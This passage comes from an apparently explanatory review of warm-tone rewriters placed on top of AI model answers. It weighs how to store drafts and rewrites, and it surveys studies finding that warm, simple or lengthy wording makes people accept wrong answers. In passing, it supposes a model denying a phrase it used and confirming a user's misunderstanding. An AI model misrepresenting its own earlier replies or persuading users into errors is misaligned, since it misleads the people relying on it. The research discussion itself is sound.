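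The choice matters most when the draft and the rewrite differ. In the earlier example about stopping a medicine, the draft said to take "at least two weeks", but the rewrite said to ease off the drug "over two weeks". Suppose the user then asks, "So I'll be finished in two weeks?" If the history contains the draft, the upstream model has the information it needs to explain that two weeks was the minimum. If it contains the rewrite, the model's next draft may confirm the user's misunderstanding and so repeat the rewriter's mistake.

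Storing only the drafts causes a different problem. The user might ask, "What do you mean by 'ease off'?" That phrase would not be in the upstream model's conversation history, so the model might deny having used it.

Storing the rewrites could also influence the upstream model's style. The model may copy the warm tone of what appear to be its own earlier replies, which would leave the rewriter less to do. But the model that decides the content and the one that adjusts the tone would then be less separate. There is evidence of this kind of influence within single answers. When Lou and colleagues fed corrected sentences back to the upstream model, its accuracy in maths rose with almost every round of correction, so the model was building on the corrected text.

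A sensible compromise is to store both versions, with a label marking the one the user saw. The history would take up more space, and the upstream model could still confuse the two. Barone and colleagues leave conversations with several turns to future work, so a team should test this itself, using follow-up questions about details that the rewriter changed.

### Trust in well-worded errors

The medical study found that patients could trust an answer that experts rated as inaccurate. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested more directly whether warm wording makes people accept wrong answers. Its warm answers were rewritten versions of neutral ones.

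The researchers gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each person saw answers from either a neutral or a warm chatbot, and half of the answers were wrong. The warm chatbot rewrote the neutral answers with emojis and emotional language, and the researchers added a standard opening ("Amazing question!") and a friendly closing line. Participants could also search the web or use other chatbots.

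When the chatbots were wrong, people agreed with the warm one more often than the neutral one (p = 0.030). Warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement (estimated log-odds effect 0.72), which would raise a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer to about 67%.

The estimate for correct answers was almost the same, at 0.66, though it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Warmth may therefore have made people more likely to accept whatever the chatbot told them. If so, whether it helps or hurts would depend on whether the upstream model is right.

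The warm chatbot didn't significantly reduce people's accuracy on the questions it got wrong (p = 0.347). Agreement and accuracy can differ because someone who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer may still choose another wrong option. The researchers also adjusted for people's general trust in chatbots, which they measured after the experiment. If the warm chatbot had raised that trust, the adjustment would hide part of its effect.

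Warmth had no clear effect on whether people checked the answers. Checking depended mostly on the person, since 82 participants visited sources other than AI tools for all six questions and 63 never did. Adding links to a rewrite would therefore do little for many of the people who most need to check it.

#### Medical advice

It isn't yet clear whether the same thing happens with medical advice. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Seitz in which empathic expressions made a medical chatbot seem warmer, which increased people's trust in it. That greater trust doesn't show that people followed more wrong advice.

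Sorin and Klang (2026) make the same distinction in *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI*. They discuss a system that adapted its explanations to clinicians' emotions. Users rated it as more reliable than a basic version that used the same prediction model. They also consider the objection that empathy may increase trust by helping people understand the advice. Better understanding should help users accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, whereas persuasion alone could make them accept more advice whether or not it is correct.

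Their proposed experiment would present correct and incorrect advice, each in empathic and neutral wording with the same clinical content. Participants would make a decision before and after seeing the advice and take a comprehension test. Yazan and colleagues varied both correctness and warmth, but they used general questions and didn't record participants' own answers before showing them the chatbot's.

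#### Clear wording

Simple wording can have a similar effect, which researchers call the easiness effect. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021) describes an experiment that replaced technical terms in medical arguments with familiar words. Readers agreed more with the claims, felt more confident in their own judgment, and were less inclined to consult an expert. The reduced interest in consulting an expert is especially worrying if a rewriter simplifies medical answers.

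Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, found part of the same pattern with animated videos. Their 179 participants judged plain-language summaries of studies more credible than scientific abstracts and felt better able to evaluate them. First showing people a video designed to counter the bias made no difference. In an earlier experiment they review, warning labels made readers more skeptical of false claims, but the easy versions were still more persuasive than the difficult ones.

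The effect isn't universal. Salzmann and colleagues also cite research that found it only when the information matched people's existing beliefs, and research in which scientific features such as references made a text more credible. None of these experiments tested a model's rewrites of its own answers.

*The Effects of a Health Care Chatbot's Complexity and Persona* found no significant difference in trust between a chatbot that used technical language and one that used plain language. But only 9 of the 71 participants said they didn't trust the chatbot, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Participants who received technical language were more likely to make large gains on a knowledge test.

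#### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Extra length can also mislead people. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth, 2024) reports that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. A warm rewrite that adds several supportive sentences could have the same effect.

The research also found that when the wording of explanations better reflected the model's confidence, users judged the model's accuracy more realistically and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An ordinary rewriter can't reliably match wording to confidence, because a confident draft may come from an uncertain model. If the upstream system can estimate its confidence, the service could send that estimate to the rewriter along with the draft. The rewriter would then need permission to change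 how certain the draft sounds, and the service would have to check those changes against the estimate.
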